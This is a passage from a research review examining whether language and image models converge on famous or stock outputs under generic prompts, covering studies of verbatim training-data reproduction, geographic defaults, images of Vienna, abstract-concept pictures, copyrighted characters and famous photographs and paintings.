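| Solving a practical problem with unusual tools | 52.0% | 55.9% |

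Tuning made the outputs more original on every task, but the comparison covered only one pair of models. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Lu and colleagues searched the web at large instead of each model's own training data. The tasks also differ. A single line of poetry written to detailed instructions leaves less room for stock phrases than several paragraphs of a novel.

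A five-word run is weak evidence of whether a model copied a particular work, and unusual wording is not always good writing. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports that language-model text with more unfamiliar word sequences often makes less sense in context.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared embeddings rather than wording. They searched all the pretraining data of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, for the closest match to each output. They divided the match's similarity to the output by the typical score for new human writing, so a score of 1 means that the output is as close to the training data as new human writing typically is. Correct answers from tuned models were generally further from the training data than correct answers from base models.

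One example shows why these scores are hard to interpret. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model answered that it isn't harmful and scored 4.88, while the tuned model warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. The reference answer was that gum passes through, so the more novel answer was also further from the reference. Davydov and colleagues searched only the pretraining data, so answers copied from the tuning data would still appear novel. They also do not identify which stage of tuning caused the change.

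### Copying under ordinary requests

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) distinguishes what a model can reproduce under special conditions from what it does reproduce in normal use. Pappu and colleagues tested the first by prompting models with the code surrounding a missing line. Normal use matters more for the question of generic prompts.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, studied ordinary use with 3,696 prompts for 15 writing tasks. They wrote some prompts themselves, such as a request for a travel blog post about Rwanda, and took others from Reddit forums and a collection of school essays. They searched the models' responses for runs of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in 10 terabytes of web text, and discounted text that the model could have taken from the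 prompt. The web text stood in for the models' private training data and ended in March 2022, so the true rates could be higher.

On average, such runs made up between 7% and 15% of a model's output. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing. Encyclopedia articles had the most, at over 27%, while half of the stories written for Reddit prompts had none. Articles about news events from before a model's training cutoff had almost twice the overlap of articles about later events, which suggests that some of the overlap comes from memory of specific texts.

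Human writing overlapped less than the models' output. Aerni and colleagues collected stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training cutoffs. The median overlap was zero for all three kinds of writing, compared with as much as 7.5% for the models. The human film reviews still averaged over 7% overlap, mainly because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 122 were copies of earlier reviews.

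Many of the matches were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Others were too specific to be coincidences, including part of a sentence about the frequency of microwaves. Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of outputs contained a matching run of 100 characters, and 0.01% contained a run of 1,000. The longest were mostly code, although Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. Models also quoted news interviews and a famous line from a film, sometimes without crediting the source.

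So the text models repeat in ordinary use is mostly stock phrases and standard code, with only a few recognizable quotations. A base model showed a similar pattern. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gave a partly trained OLMo 2 model the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data. The texts the model continued word for word were often software licences and other boilerplate, which appear in huge numbers of documents but aren't famous in the way a novel is.

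The matching threshold has a large effect on the rates. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* cites a 2025 test in which open models continued short snippets from Wikipedia. Only 0.16% to 1.4% of the tokens they produced belonged to runs of at least 50 tokens from the training data. Fifty tokens are about 150 to 200 characters, three or four times the threshold that Aerni and colleagues used.

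Aerni and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results don't show whether tuning increased or reduced the overlap.

### Hidden and removed memories

When a tuned model stops reproducing a text, it may have lost the text, or it may still store the text but rarely output it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that further fine-tuning made tuned models reproduce text from books verbatim when they had not done so before, so the earlier tuning had hidden the text without removing it. They also found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce a great deal of text from the books, while the tuned version reproduced almost none.

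The result is different when training keeps a model from memorizing text in the first place. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers excluded some tokens from the prediction task during pretraining, so that it would not learn long passages as unbroken sequences. The paper reports no verbatim recall of test passages from old books, even after the model had seen a passage 128 times. The developers tested base models, so tuning could not have been hiding the passages.

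The distinction also affects how to interpret the 319 memorized lines of code. Pappu and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, so a line counted as lost once another completion became more likely. Suppose reinforcement learning reduced a line's probability from 60% to 30% and raised another completion's to 70%. The line would count as lost, even though the model would still produce it in 30% of ordinary samples. Some of the lines that seemed to disappear may therefore have remained in the model.

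Hiding a text still matters for generic prompts because it lowers the text's share of the outputs. Developers also train models not to recite copyrighted works. That training may account for a drop in recitation after tuning, and it could offset any tendency of raters to favor familiar text.

### Variety and copying

Lower variety and more copying don't reliably go together in text. In one run by Pappu and colleagues with a very weak KL penalty, the model answered every prompt with "#", the character that starts a comment in Python. Comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the programs with a missing line, and the researchers had labeled all of these programs as preferred. The reward model had therefore probably learned to favor comments. The model had collapsed onto a common feature of its data rather than a particular program.

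Consistent with this, Aerni and colleagues found that the overlap with web text barely changed when they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0, a setting at which a model gives essentially the same answer every time.

Tuning usually makes creative writing more predictable. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that instruction tuning significantly lowered models' uncertainty about their own text in 18 of 22 comparisons. But a model can assign high probability to a sentence that appears nowhere in its training data. The results from Lu and colleagues are the best evidence that tuning increases overlap with existing text, but they could reflect a shared style rather than copying.

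None of these studies measured variety and copying together, on the same generic prompts, at each stage of tuning. Davydov and colleagues came closest, but they gave base models an empty prompt and tuned models the instruction "Generate a text", so the prompt changed along with the model. Olmo 3's public checkpoints and data would allow a better test. Researchers could give each checkpoint the same openings for a story, a poem and a joke, with the same sampling settings. They could then measure how varied the outputs are, find each output's longest match in the pretraining and tuning data, and record whether that match comes from a well-known work or from boilerplate.

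## Generic prompts put to public models

Most of the experiments so far control the model well but use prompts that are unlikely to return a famous work. In tests of public models, researchers use prompts that can return famous examples, such as requests for a city, a country or a picture of freedom, and count the answers. But the companies choose the training data, tuning and sampling settings and rarely disclose them all. Some of these models return the same famous answer almost every time, while others repeat answers that aren't famous.

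### Thirty pictures of Vienna

Liu and colleagues sent the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" to five OpenAI image models, using default settings and 30 separate sessions for each model. They also sent it to GPT-4o, a language model that rewrites the request before passing it to an image model. The prompt names a city but no building, so the model determines which landmark appears. The researchers recorded the landmark in the foreground of each picture.

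| Model | St. Stephen's Cathedral | Another Vienna landmark | None identified | Effective landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 1.90 |
| DALL·E 3 | 22 | 5 | 3 | 1.46 |
| GPT Image 1 Mini | 19 | 11 | 0 | 2.09 |
| GPT Image 1 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 1.07 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o with an image model | 21 | 9 | 0 | 1.96 |

The last column is the order-2 Hill number for the pictures with an identified landmark. GPT Image 1 drew the cathedral 29 times and the Karlskirche, a baroque church, once. The shares are 0.967 and 0.033, their squares add up to 0.936, and 1 / 0.936 is about 1.07. The landmarks were therefore only slightly more varied than if all 30 pictures had shown the cathedral.

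With so few pictures per model, chance could easily explain a difference like 60% versus 73%, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 97% for GPT Image 1 and 60% for GPT Image 1.5. The counts may understate how often the cathedral appears, because they cover only the foreground. When GPT Image 1 Mini put St. Peter's Church in front of the cathedral, Liu and colleagues recorded the church.

GPT Image 1 converged on a famous exemplar, but it didn't necessarily copy a photograph. One of GPT-4o's pictures shows the cathedral in front of the State Opera, although nobody at that viewpoint could see both. The study didn't compare the pictures with training images, so some of the others could be closer to existing photographs.

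### Failed pictures, similar buildings and rewritten prompts

Liu and colleagues report that DALL·E 2, the oldest model, spread its pictures most evenly over different landmarks. That ranking depends on counting its ten failures as one more kind of landmark, which gives it a Hill number of 2.9, the highest of any model. Without them its Hill number is 1.9, and GPT Image 1.5, the newest model, leads with 2.4. Five of the failures resembled buildings in other cities, such as Milan Cathedral and Ulm Minster, and two were notable only for misspelled lettering such as "VIEEN". Much of DALL·E 2's variety therefore consisted of mistakes, as does some of the variety that language models lose in tuning.

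GPT Image 1.5 also did best on a second measure, which gives less credit for variety among similar landmarks. At order 2, this measure is

1 / (sum over all pairs of similarity × share × share)

where the pairs include each landmark with itself, at a similarity of 1. The similarities come from Wikidata, a public database that links each item to broader categories. Two landmarks that are d links apart have a similarity of 1 / (1 + d). The cathedral and the Karlskirche are three links apart, which gives 0.25, while the cathedral and the State Opera are four links apart, which gives 0.20. A model that split its pictures equally between the two churches would score 1.60, and one that split them between the cathedral and the opera house would score 1.67, so the correction hardly separates a second church from an opera house.

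With the failures left out and this correction applied, GPT Image 1.5 scores about 1.8 and DALL·E 2 about 1.6. Leaving out the failures had already put GPT Image 1.5 ahead, so the similarity of the buildings isn't needed to explain the change in ranking.

DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o both rewrite the user's prompt, usually into a longer description that names landmarks. Liu and colleagues compared the first landmark in each rewritten prompt with the main landmark in the picture made from it, and found more variety in the prompts. Most of the extra variety comes from the Danube, which came first in seven of DALL·E 3's prompts and six of GPT-4o's but was never the main landmark of a picture. Without those prompts, the Hill number falls to 1.1 for DALL·E 3's prompts and 1.6 for GPT-4o's, lower than for their pictures.

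Rewriting can make a generic request specific before it reaches the image model. In each system, 18 of the 30 rewritten prompts named the cathedral first. But the cathedral also appeared when the prompt didn't name it. GPT Image 1, which received the original prompt, had the highest share of cathedrals. Five of the rewritten prompts contained no identifiable landmark, and all five resulting pictures still showed the cathedral.

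### Places that language models name

The same group tested language models with a standard task from cognitive psychology, in which people name examples of a category. *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (2026) covers 11 models and 297 geographic categories, and finds that the same places recur across categories, models and sampling temperatures. *Geography According to ChatGPT* (Janowicz, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the results: all 11 models consistently named the San Diego Zoo when asked for a zoo, ten named the Everglades for a wetland, and eight mostly named Paris for a city. The researchers describe these places as prototypical, but Paris is famous rather than typical, so the answers are better evidence that models converge on famous examples.

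Janowicz and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for a country 200 times with each of two wordings, at a temperature of 0.3. "Name a country, please" produced Japan 168 times, while "Please name a country" produced Canada 104 times. They argue that moving the word "please" shouldn't change the default answer if it simply reflected how common a country is in the training data.

The low temperature makes this argument weaker than it looks. Only two countries appeared at that setting, and with the first wording Japan led Canada by 168 to 32, or about 5 to 1. A temperature of 0.3 raises probabilities to the power 3.3. If the first token settles which country the model names, Japan's lead before that adjustment was only about 1.6 to 1. With the second wording, the two countries were almost tied. A small change in the model's probabilities can therefore change its default country, and much of that country's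 apparent lead comes from the low temperature.

Janowicz and colleagues suggest measuring how strong a default is by raising the temperature until some other answer appears more often than a chosen threshold. The higher the temperature needed, the stronger the default. *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) reviews results for ten models and reports that variety generally rises with temperature, but that the extra variety may reduce accuracy somewhat.

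Comparing models gives better evidence that fame alone doesn't decide the answer. GPT-4.1 named Brazil in 190 of 200 requests, but GPT-5 mostly named Japan and mentioned Brazil only four times, though Brazil can't have become much less famous between the two. *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* (2025) similarly reports that the places models name most often are not correspondingly prominent in the real world.

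Newer language models often give less varied answers than older ones. GPT-3.5 named a wider range of places than several of its successors, and the 2026 review concludes that current training and tuning probably reduce geographic variety. Janowicz and colleagues suggest that changes in alignment, or efforts to stop models from making things up, could be responsible. Both explanations are plausible, but successive models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tuning.

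### Favorites that are not landmarks

In *Stochastic Streets* (2026), Fu, Campo-Nazareno and colleagues asked six language models for a random address in Amsterdam, Madrid, Paris or Rome. They told the models to give every street the same chance, so favoring well-known places would be a mistake. They sent each request 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. Madrid has about 10,000 streets, so few should have appeared more than once, but the street a model gave most often there appeared more than 200 times, and in one case more than 600.

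Many of the models' favorites were not famous. The researchers had ChatGPT list the ten most important streets in each city and compared them with the ten the models named most often. Only 11 of the models' 40 favorites (27.5%) were on ChatGPT's lists. That is still far more than random choice would produce, so fame or frequency probably has some influence. In Madrid, the models often chose the well-known Calle de Alcalá, but Gran Vía, first on ChatGPT's list, didn't make their top ten.

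The order in which a language model writes an address may explain this. Most streets in Madrid have names that begin with "Calle", and GPT-4.1 gave "C" a 99.87% probability of being the first token and "Gran" less than 0.0005%. Starting with "C" rules out Gran Vía before the street's fame can affect the answer. The same effect could exclude a famous work whose title or first line begins with an unlikely word.

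Some common answers don't refer to anything real. Four of the five Madrid streets that Qwen3-8B named most often are missing from the city's official list, including "Calle de las Flores", a plausible name meaning "street of the flowers". Here the model converged on something typical that matches no real example.

Image models can also favor a type of place over a particular one. In *AI's Blind Spots*, Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2025) generated 150 pictures for each US state and each state capital with FLUX 1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The pictures favored big-city settings and underrepresented rural states and smaller cities. The models also had trouble with American places that have European-sounding names, such as Frankfort, the capital of Kentucky. A better-known namesake may displace the place named in the prompt, although Beneduce and colleagues say only that the models failed to tell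 the places apart.

### Wedding rings and birds in flight

An abstract word has no famous landmark or fixed appearance, so the prompt leaves the imagery to the model. *ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested six image models on 150 Chinese words for abstract concepts, such as loyalty, marriage and freedom. The prompt gave the word and asked for a picture that expressed it, with no text in it. Each model made three pictures per concept, 2,700 in total across the six models.

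To judge whether a picture conveyed the concept, the researchers turned dictionary definitions into weighted questions. For loyalty, one question is whether one person supports another rather than just standing nearby. A language model that can interpret images answered the questions, and a picture passed if its weighted score was at least 0.6 out of 1. Another model described the metaphor in each picture so the researchers could group pictures that shared one. Their metaphor score is 0 if all three pictures share a metaphor and about 1.58 if all three differ.

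| Model | Pictures that passed | Average distance between pictures | Metaphor score | Concepts with little variety of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.4% | 0.173 | 0.52 | 112 of 150 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 79.6% | 0.246 | 1.01 | 49 of 150 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 53.6% | 0.228 | 0.92 | 65 of 150 |
| GLM-Image | 48.7% | 0.274 | 1.28 | 19 of 150 |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 0.297 | 1.15 | 26 of 150 |
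| NextStep-1.1 | 10.2% | 0.286 | 0.97 | 37 of 150 |

GPT-Image-2 conveyed the concepts best, but its pictures varied the least. It repeatedly drew wedding rings and hearts for marriage and a bird in flight for freedom. These are stock symbols rather than famous works, so the result is evidence that the model converges on a prototype.

Failed pictures probably account for some of the variety in the weaker models' output, since there are more ways to miss a concept than to convey it. Gemini 3.1 Flash is a fairer comparison with GPT-Image-2 because it also passed most of the time. Its metaphor score was almost twice that of GPT-Image-2, which suggests a model can convey most of these concepts without returning to the same symbol so often.

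Pictures in different styles can still repeat the same idea. NextStep-1.1's pictures looked quite different from each other, but for 31% of concepts their metaphors varied less than average even though their visual variety was above average. GLM-Image had the most varied metaphors of any model, but it still used only one for tradition and one for good fortune. Wang and colleagues suggest that concepts with conventional symbols are especially prone to this repetition.

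The scores for individual pictures are rough. On 90 pictures that people also rated, the automatic scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with the human scores, while the human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. Three pictures per concept is also a small sample. The difference in variety between GPT-Image-2 and the other models is better supported, because it appears in all three measures and covers 150 concepts.

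### The video game plumber

The best-known cases of generic prompts returning something famous involve characters. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), He, Huang and colleagues found that the words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. They studied 50 characters from films, cartoons and games, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. They ran most of their tests on open image models, such as Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, and some on OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and a video model.

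To choose the keywords, the researchers had GPT-4 list words that describe a character's appearance. They then ranked the words in several ways, for instance by how close each word's embedding was to that of the character's name. The best ranking came from counting how often each word appeared with the name in the captions of LAION's public collection of web images. Counts from text-only collections generally worked less well. This suggests that the models had learned to associate ordinary words with a character from captions that contained both.

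Playground v2.5 produced about 60% of the 50 characters when the prompts named them. It produced about 48% from descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name, and almost as many from five keywords taken from LAION. Twenty keywords produced more characters than the long descriptions did. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, judged whether each picture showed the character, and it was right 82.5% of the time.

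These figures don't show how often ordinary users get a famous character by accident, because the researchers picked words likely to produce a particular one. "Plumber" is a generic word, but few plumbers in video games are as well known as Mario. If nearly every training picture of a video game plumber shows him, a model that matches its training data will draw him nearly every time, even without amplification. "A video game character" would be a better test of convergence because many famous characters fit it.

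He and colleagues also tested ways to avoid generating the characters. One was to have GPT-4 rewrite the prompt, as DALL·E 3 does. Another was to add a negative prompt, which lists things the picture should not contain. The table gives the average number of characters, out of 50, that Playground v2.5 still produced.

| Negative prompt | Prompt with the character's name | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
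| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

With rewriting alone, almost half of the characters still appeared. The rewritten prompt for Mario still described a mustache, a red cap and blue overalls. On average, rewritten prompts that failed contained more of the LAION keywords than those that succeeded. Combining rewriting with a full negative prompt worked much better, and the pictures still had the general features a user would want, such as a plumber for Mario. With Stable Diffusion XL, this combination reduced the number of characters that appeared from 33 to fewer than 2.

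Negative prompts work through guidance. Guidance normally pushes the output away from the prediction the model makes without a prompt. With a negative prompt, the sampler instead pushes away from a prediction for the unwanted content. The negative prompt has no effect at a guidance scale of 1, and the push gets stronger at higher scales. Guidance might draw a model toward Mario, but it can also steer the model away from him if the negative prompt describes him.

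### Competing explanations

None of these researchers changed the guidance scale or compared a model before and after tuning. Their results are compatible with a push toward famous examples, but also with other explanations.

The Vienna study lacks a figure for the cathedral's share of the training pictures. GPT Image 1.5's output would match a share of 60% and GPT Image 1's would match 97%, so both models might reflect their training data accurately if those data differ.

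The mathematics of guidance gives a reason to expect that guidance would make the cathedral more common in pictures for a prompt like "Vienna". Guidance favors pictures that clearly match the prompt, and the cathedral identifies Vienna much more clearly than an ordinary street, which could equally be in Prague or Budapest. Suppose that 60% of unguided pictures show the cathedral and 40% show ordinary streets, and that the prompt multiplies the cathedral's share by twice as much as the streets' share. Under the tilted target at a guidance scale of 3, the cathedral's share would rise to 86%. The same reasoning gives less reason to expect Paris from the prompt "a city", because a picture of Paris is at least as much evidence for "Paris" as for "a city".

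People might also give the famous answer. Liu and colleagues note that people commonly associate a city with its central landmarks, and a user who asks for a picture of Vienna may want one that is recognizably Vienna. Since one person could reasonably choose the cathedral every time, it is more useful to compare a model's images with the answers of many people who each answer once. If 60 of 100 people chose the cathedral, GPT Image 1.5 would match them and GPT Image 1 would be far less varied. Neither the Vienna study nor the benchmark of abstract concepts collected such answers.

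### The studios' suits against Midjourney

The film studios Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an image-generation company, in June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued a few months later. Disney and Universal complained that Midjourney's models can generate characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader (Sizov, 2026, *Midjourney*). Midjourney replies that training on pictures of copyrighted characters is fair use, an exception in US copyright law.

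A picture of Darth Vader shows that a model can produce him, but not how often it does so when nobody asks for him. Midjourney has asked the studios to hand over every prompt they tried on its service and every result, including those that showed none of their characters, which would help measure this. Twenty pictures of Darth Vader from 25 generic prompts would indicate a strong tendency to return him, while 20 from 2,000 would indicate a weak one.

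Midjourney and the studios have also fought over the studios' own use of AI. A magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some information about this use but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Midjourney asked for more information in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*; Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). It argues that if the studios themselves train models on unlicensed work, the practice is normal in the industry. The studios' lead lawyer has called the requests a fishing expedition. Midjourney has also tried to narrow the case by citing a Supreme Court ruling on liability for other people's infringement. The studios oppose this and say the ruling still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement (Law360, *Disney,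 Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*).

The suits are now consolidated, and the two sides were still exchanging evidence in the autumn of 2026. On September 29, the magistrate judge ordered Midjourney to copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 through 8 into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, as described in PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). With that data, the studios' experts could count how often Darth Vader appears in each version's training pictures and compare that rate with how often he appears in its outputs. Outside researchers can't make that comparison unless the data or the counts become public.

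## Prompts that name or describe famous works

The prompts in the previous section did not name the landmarks and characters that appeared. Other researchers give a model a famous work's title or a description of it and check whether the picture appears. Some then change the wording to see when it stops appearing. If a model rarely produces a picture when given its title, that picture is unlikely to dominate the outputs for "a painting" or "a photograph".

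### Twenty-six famous photographs

*The Iconicity of the Generated Image* (van Noord and Garcia, 2025) examines whether the most widely reproduced photographs have an outsized influence on image models. It covers 26 of them, including Dorothea Lange's *Migrant Mother* and Joe Rosenthal's picture of marines raising a flag on Iwo Jima. All 26 appear in LAION-5B, a public collection of training images. Van Noord and Garcia wrote three prompts for each photograph: its usual name, the name after "A photograph of", and a description. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 each made 50 images per prompt, 7,800 in total.

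Their first test was data attribution, which estimates how much a training image influenced an output. Retraining the model without that image would be the definitive test, but it would take far too much computation. They instead used a detector that other researchers had trained on outputs with known sources. It compared each image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the 26 icons and a million other pictures, and estimated the probability that each of these had influenced the image. They averaged each icon's probability over the 50 images for each prompt and counted the icon as influential if the average reached 1%.

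By that low standard, the icon was influential for 8 of the 26 names and 18 of the 26 descriptions. For 11 of those 18 descriptions, the score was below 10%.

In a separate test, eight volunteers looked at one image generated from each name and one from each description. Without seeing the original, they said whether they recognized the picture each image was based on. The table compares the two tests for five photographs.

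| Photograph | Influence, name | Influence, description | Recognized, name | Recognized, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Raising the Flag on Iwo Jima* | 32.6% | 50.7% | 43% | 43% |
| *Guerrillero Heroico* (Che Guevara) | under 1% | 69.4% | 0% | 57% |
| *V-J Day in Times Square* | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0% | 83% |
| *A Man on the Moon* | 9.0% | 12.6% | 86% | 71% |
| *Migrant Mother* | under 1% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |

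Across all 26 photographs, the volunteers recognized 13% of the images made from names and 26% of those made from descriptions. For six of the photographs, nobody recognized the images made from either prompt. These figures are rough, because there were few volunteers and some may never have seen the originals.

The attribution scores in the table also seem unreliable. Most volunteers recognized the kiss in Times Square from its description, yet the detector gave the photograph an influence of only 2.3%. The detector can also overestimate influence. It attributed images of a starving child and a vulture to Kevin Carter's photograph of that scene, although they differed from it in composition and look. It seems to respond mainly to subject matter, so a high score doesn't establish that the model drew on the photograph.

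In a comparison of embeddings, images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 made from a photograph's name had an average similarity of 0.65 to the photograph but 0.85 to each other. The model therefore produced a consistent picture for each name, but usually not the famous one. The ordinary meanings of the words in the prompts strongly affected the images. Prompts for *Migrant Mother* produced a stereotype of a migrant, and prompts containing "tank" or "soldier" mostly produced pictures that looked like cartoons or video games.

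### Titles of paintings, albums and films

*The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) found famous works in generated images much more often. It tested 767 titles, each with Wikipedia articles in more than 20 languages. Of these, 374 belong to still images, mostly paintings and album covers, and the rest to films and television series. The study used each title alone as the prompt and excluded titles that contain a name, such as *Mona Lisa*. Five models made ten images per title.

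They score whether a work is recognizable separately from how much of it is reused. An image of a still work counts as recognized if its CLIP similarity to the original is above 0.7. To measure reuse, they divide both images into 16 tiles and count the generated tiles that closely match any tile of the original. If four tiles match, reuse is 25%. These measures agreed fairly well with people's judgments of 1,000 pairs of images.

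They also tried replacing a single word with a synonym, so that *The Scream* became "The Shriek", and describing the picture without identifying it. The table covers only the still images. Its last two columns give the share of recognized titles that each model still recognized after the rewording.

| Model | Images recognized | Tiles reused in recognized images | Titles kept, synonym | Titles kept, description |
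|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 62% | 28% | 31% | 35% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 57% | 25% | 24% | 28% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 54% | 17% | 12% | 13% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 49% | 26% | 27% | 22% |
| Flux Schnell | 40% | 11% | 12% | 27% |

For *Pillars of Creation*, the Hubble telescope's picture of columns of gas in space, Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion 3 made a recognizable version every time, and Flux Schnell never did. Imagen 4 reused every tile, while Stable Diffusion 3 reused about a quarter of them.

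The rewording results suggest that reproducing famous works depends heavily on using their exact titles. When one word of the title was changed, every model stopped reproducing at least two thirds of the works, and those it still reproduced had fewer reused tiles. A generic prompt such as "a painting" is further from the title of *The Scream* than "The Shriek" is, and it contains far less information about the picture than a description does.

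### Why the two studies disagree

Van Noord and Garcia conclude that iconic images have no special status in image models. However, the models that De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic tested returned a recognizable version of a painting, album cover or other still image about half the time, and did so more often for films and series. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of works. The first study used only photographs, all from 1936 or later. Only about 25 of the second study's 767 titles are photographs, and the models returned recognizable versions of its older still images much more readily than of its recent ones.

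The studies also tested recognition differently, since the eight volunteers had to recall the original from memory, while the people who checked the second study's scores saw both pictures side by side. The studies' embedding similarities are closer than their conclusions suggest. Images generated from the photographs' names averaged 0.65, only slightly below the second study's cutoff of 0.7, so many individual images could have passed it, assuming that the two versions of CLIP give comparable scores.

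The two studies shared no models and described the works differently. The first study's descriptions often named people and events, such as Che Guevara or the battle of Iwo Jima, and brought the images closer to the originals. The second study's descriptions left out such details, and most of the works no longer appeared in the output. In both studies, a distinctive name seems to have helped the models reproduce a work more than a description of the picture did.

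Neither study varied the guidance scale within a model. The scales were 6 and 7 for the photographs and ranged from 3.5 (Flux Schnell) to 7.5 (Stable Diffusion 2 and XL) for the titles. The results therefore measure the pull of famous works at one setting per model and can't show whether guidance strengthens it. Flux Schnell had the lowest listed scale and the lowest recognition, but it also differs from the other models in design, training and number of sampling steps.

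### "The Kiss" and "Wish You Were Here"

Some famous works fail to appear even when the prompt gives their exact titles. To find out why, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic compared recognition in Stable Diffusion 2.1 with several features of each work. They used LAION-400M, a smaller public collection, as a stand-in for the model's training data. The table gives rank correlations for the still images.

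| Feature | Correlation with recognition |
|---|---|
| Creation date | −0.63 |
| Text uniqueness | 0.50 |
| Predicted memorability of the image | 0.32 |
| Number of related training images | 0.16 |
| Number of Wikipedia language editions | −0.12 |

Text uniqueness measures how different a title is from the captions most similar to it. A title scores low if many other captions use nearly the same words. The measure loosely resembles the likelihood ratio that guidance amplifies, since both reflect how specific the words are to a picture.

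"The Kiss", "Wish You Were Here" and "A Night at the Opera" all appear often in the training captions, but their text uniqueness is below 0.1 and the model almost never returned the famous work. Gustav Klimt's painting is only one of many pictures that someone might caption "the kiss". "Wish you were here" is a standard postcard phrase as well as the title of a Pink Floyd album. By contrast, "The Dark Side of the Moon", another Pink Floyd album, typically produces the prism and rainbow from its cover instead of a lunar landscape.

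These everyday phrases are the study's closest equivalent to generic prompts, and their results are evidence against a general pull toward famous works. The model used a guidance scale of 7.5, so strong guidance was not enough to make the famous picture dominate. Guidance may still have made the picture somewhat more common. With ten images per title, a work that makes up 10% of the outputs would fail to appear about a third of the time.

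The number of related training images had only a modest effect, but the count excluded near-identical copies, which matter most for memorization. The effect of creation date may partly reflect the type of work, because the older works are mostly paintings and the recent ones include many album covers. Fame, measured by Wikipedia editions, had no clear relationship with recognition, but the study included only well-known works, so it can't show how famous works compare with obscure ones.

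### Rewording prompts for Van Gogh's paintings

*Memory Triggers*, an earlier study by Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023), offers an explanation for why only some phrases produce images of a famous work. They found about 90,000 captions in LAION-400M that mention Van Gogh and grouped the captioned images into clusters of near-identical pictures. The largest cluster showed *The Starry Night*. They then wrote prompts that moved gradually away from the usual captions and generated 500 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the share of images that closely resembled the painting.

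| Prompt | *The Starry Night* | *Almond Blossom* | *Sunflowers* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Van Gogh" and the key words only | 64.6% | 87.2% | 83.4% |
| An unrelated scene that includes the same words | 18.6% | 37.0% | 25.8% |
| A sentence without "Van Gogh" | 35.6% | 5.4% | not tested |

The unrelated scenes included robots painting during a power cut and a video game with a character called Van Gogh. The paintings appeared much less often in these scenes, although the prompts still contained the artist's name and the key words. The researchers set a different similarity threshold by hand for each painting, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

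The 35.6% came from a whimsical sentence that mentioned "this starry night" but not Van Gogh. A user could easily write that phrase without thinking of the painting, much as ordinary keywords could bring up Mario. "Starry night" therefore has a quite different effect from "the kiss", although both are ordinary phrases and titles of famous paintings.

Naseh and colleagues suggest that such differences arise partly because a work makes up a larger share of the training images for some phrases than for others. Van Gogh's paintings account for about 52% of the images whose captions contain "almond" and "blossoming", but only about 2% of those with "sunflowers". A model that reproduced these proportions would often return *Almond Blossom* for "almond" and "blossoming" but rarely return *Sunflowers* for "sunflowers". The number of copies alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will return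 a painting, because the painting can appear thousands of times and still be a tiny share of the images captioned with a common word.

The almond prompt without Van Gogh's name returned the painting only 5.4% of the time, far below 52%. Because that prompt also asked for a digital animation, comparing the two figures isn't a fair test of amplification, but it does show that the rest of a prompt can easily override a strong association.

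### An artist's name with an ordinary scene

A prompt that names an artist but no work leaves the model more freedom, but famous paintings still often shape the result. In *Beyond Starry Night*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four open models draw 1,000 neutral scenes in the style of Van Gogh. Although the prompts asked for neither, about 55% of the images had a swirling sky like the one in *The Starry Night*, and about 17% had cypresses.

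For Qi Baishi, a Chinese ink painter, the same models' most common addition was a generic ink-painting background of mountains, pines or mist, which appeared in about 45% of images. So his name brought up a general type of painting, whereas the other artist's name brought up features of a particular famous one.

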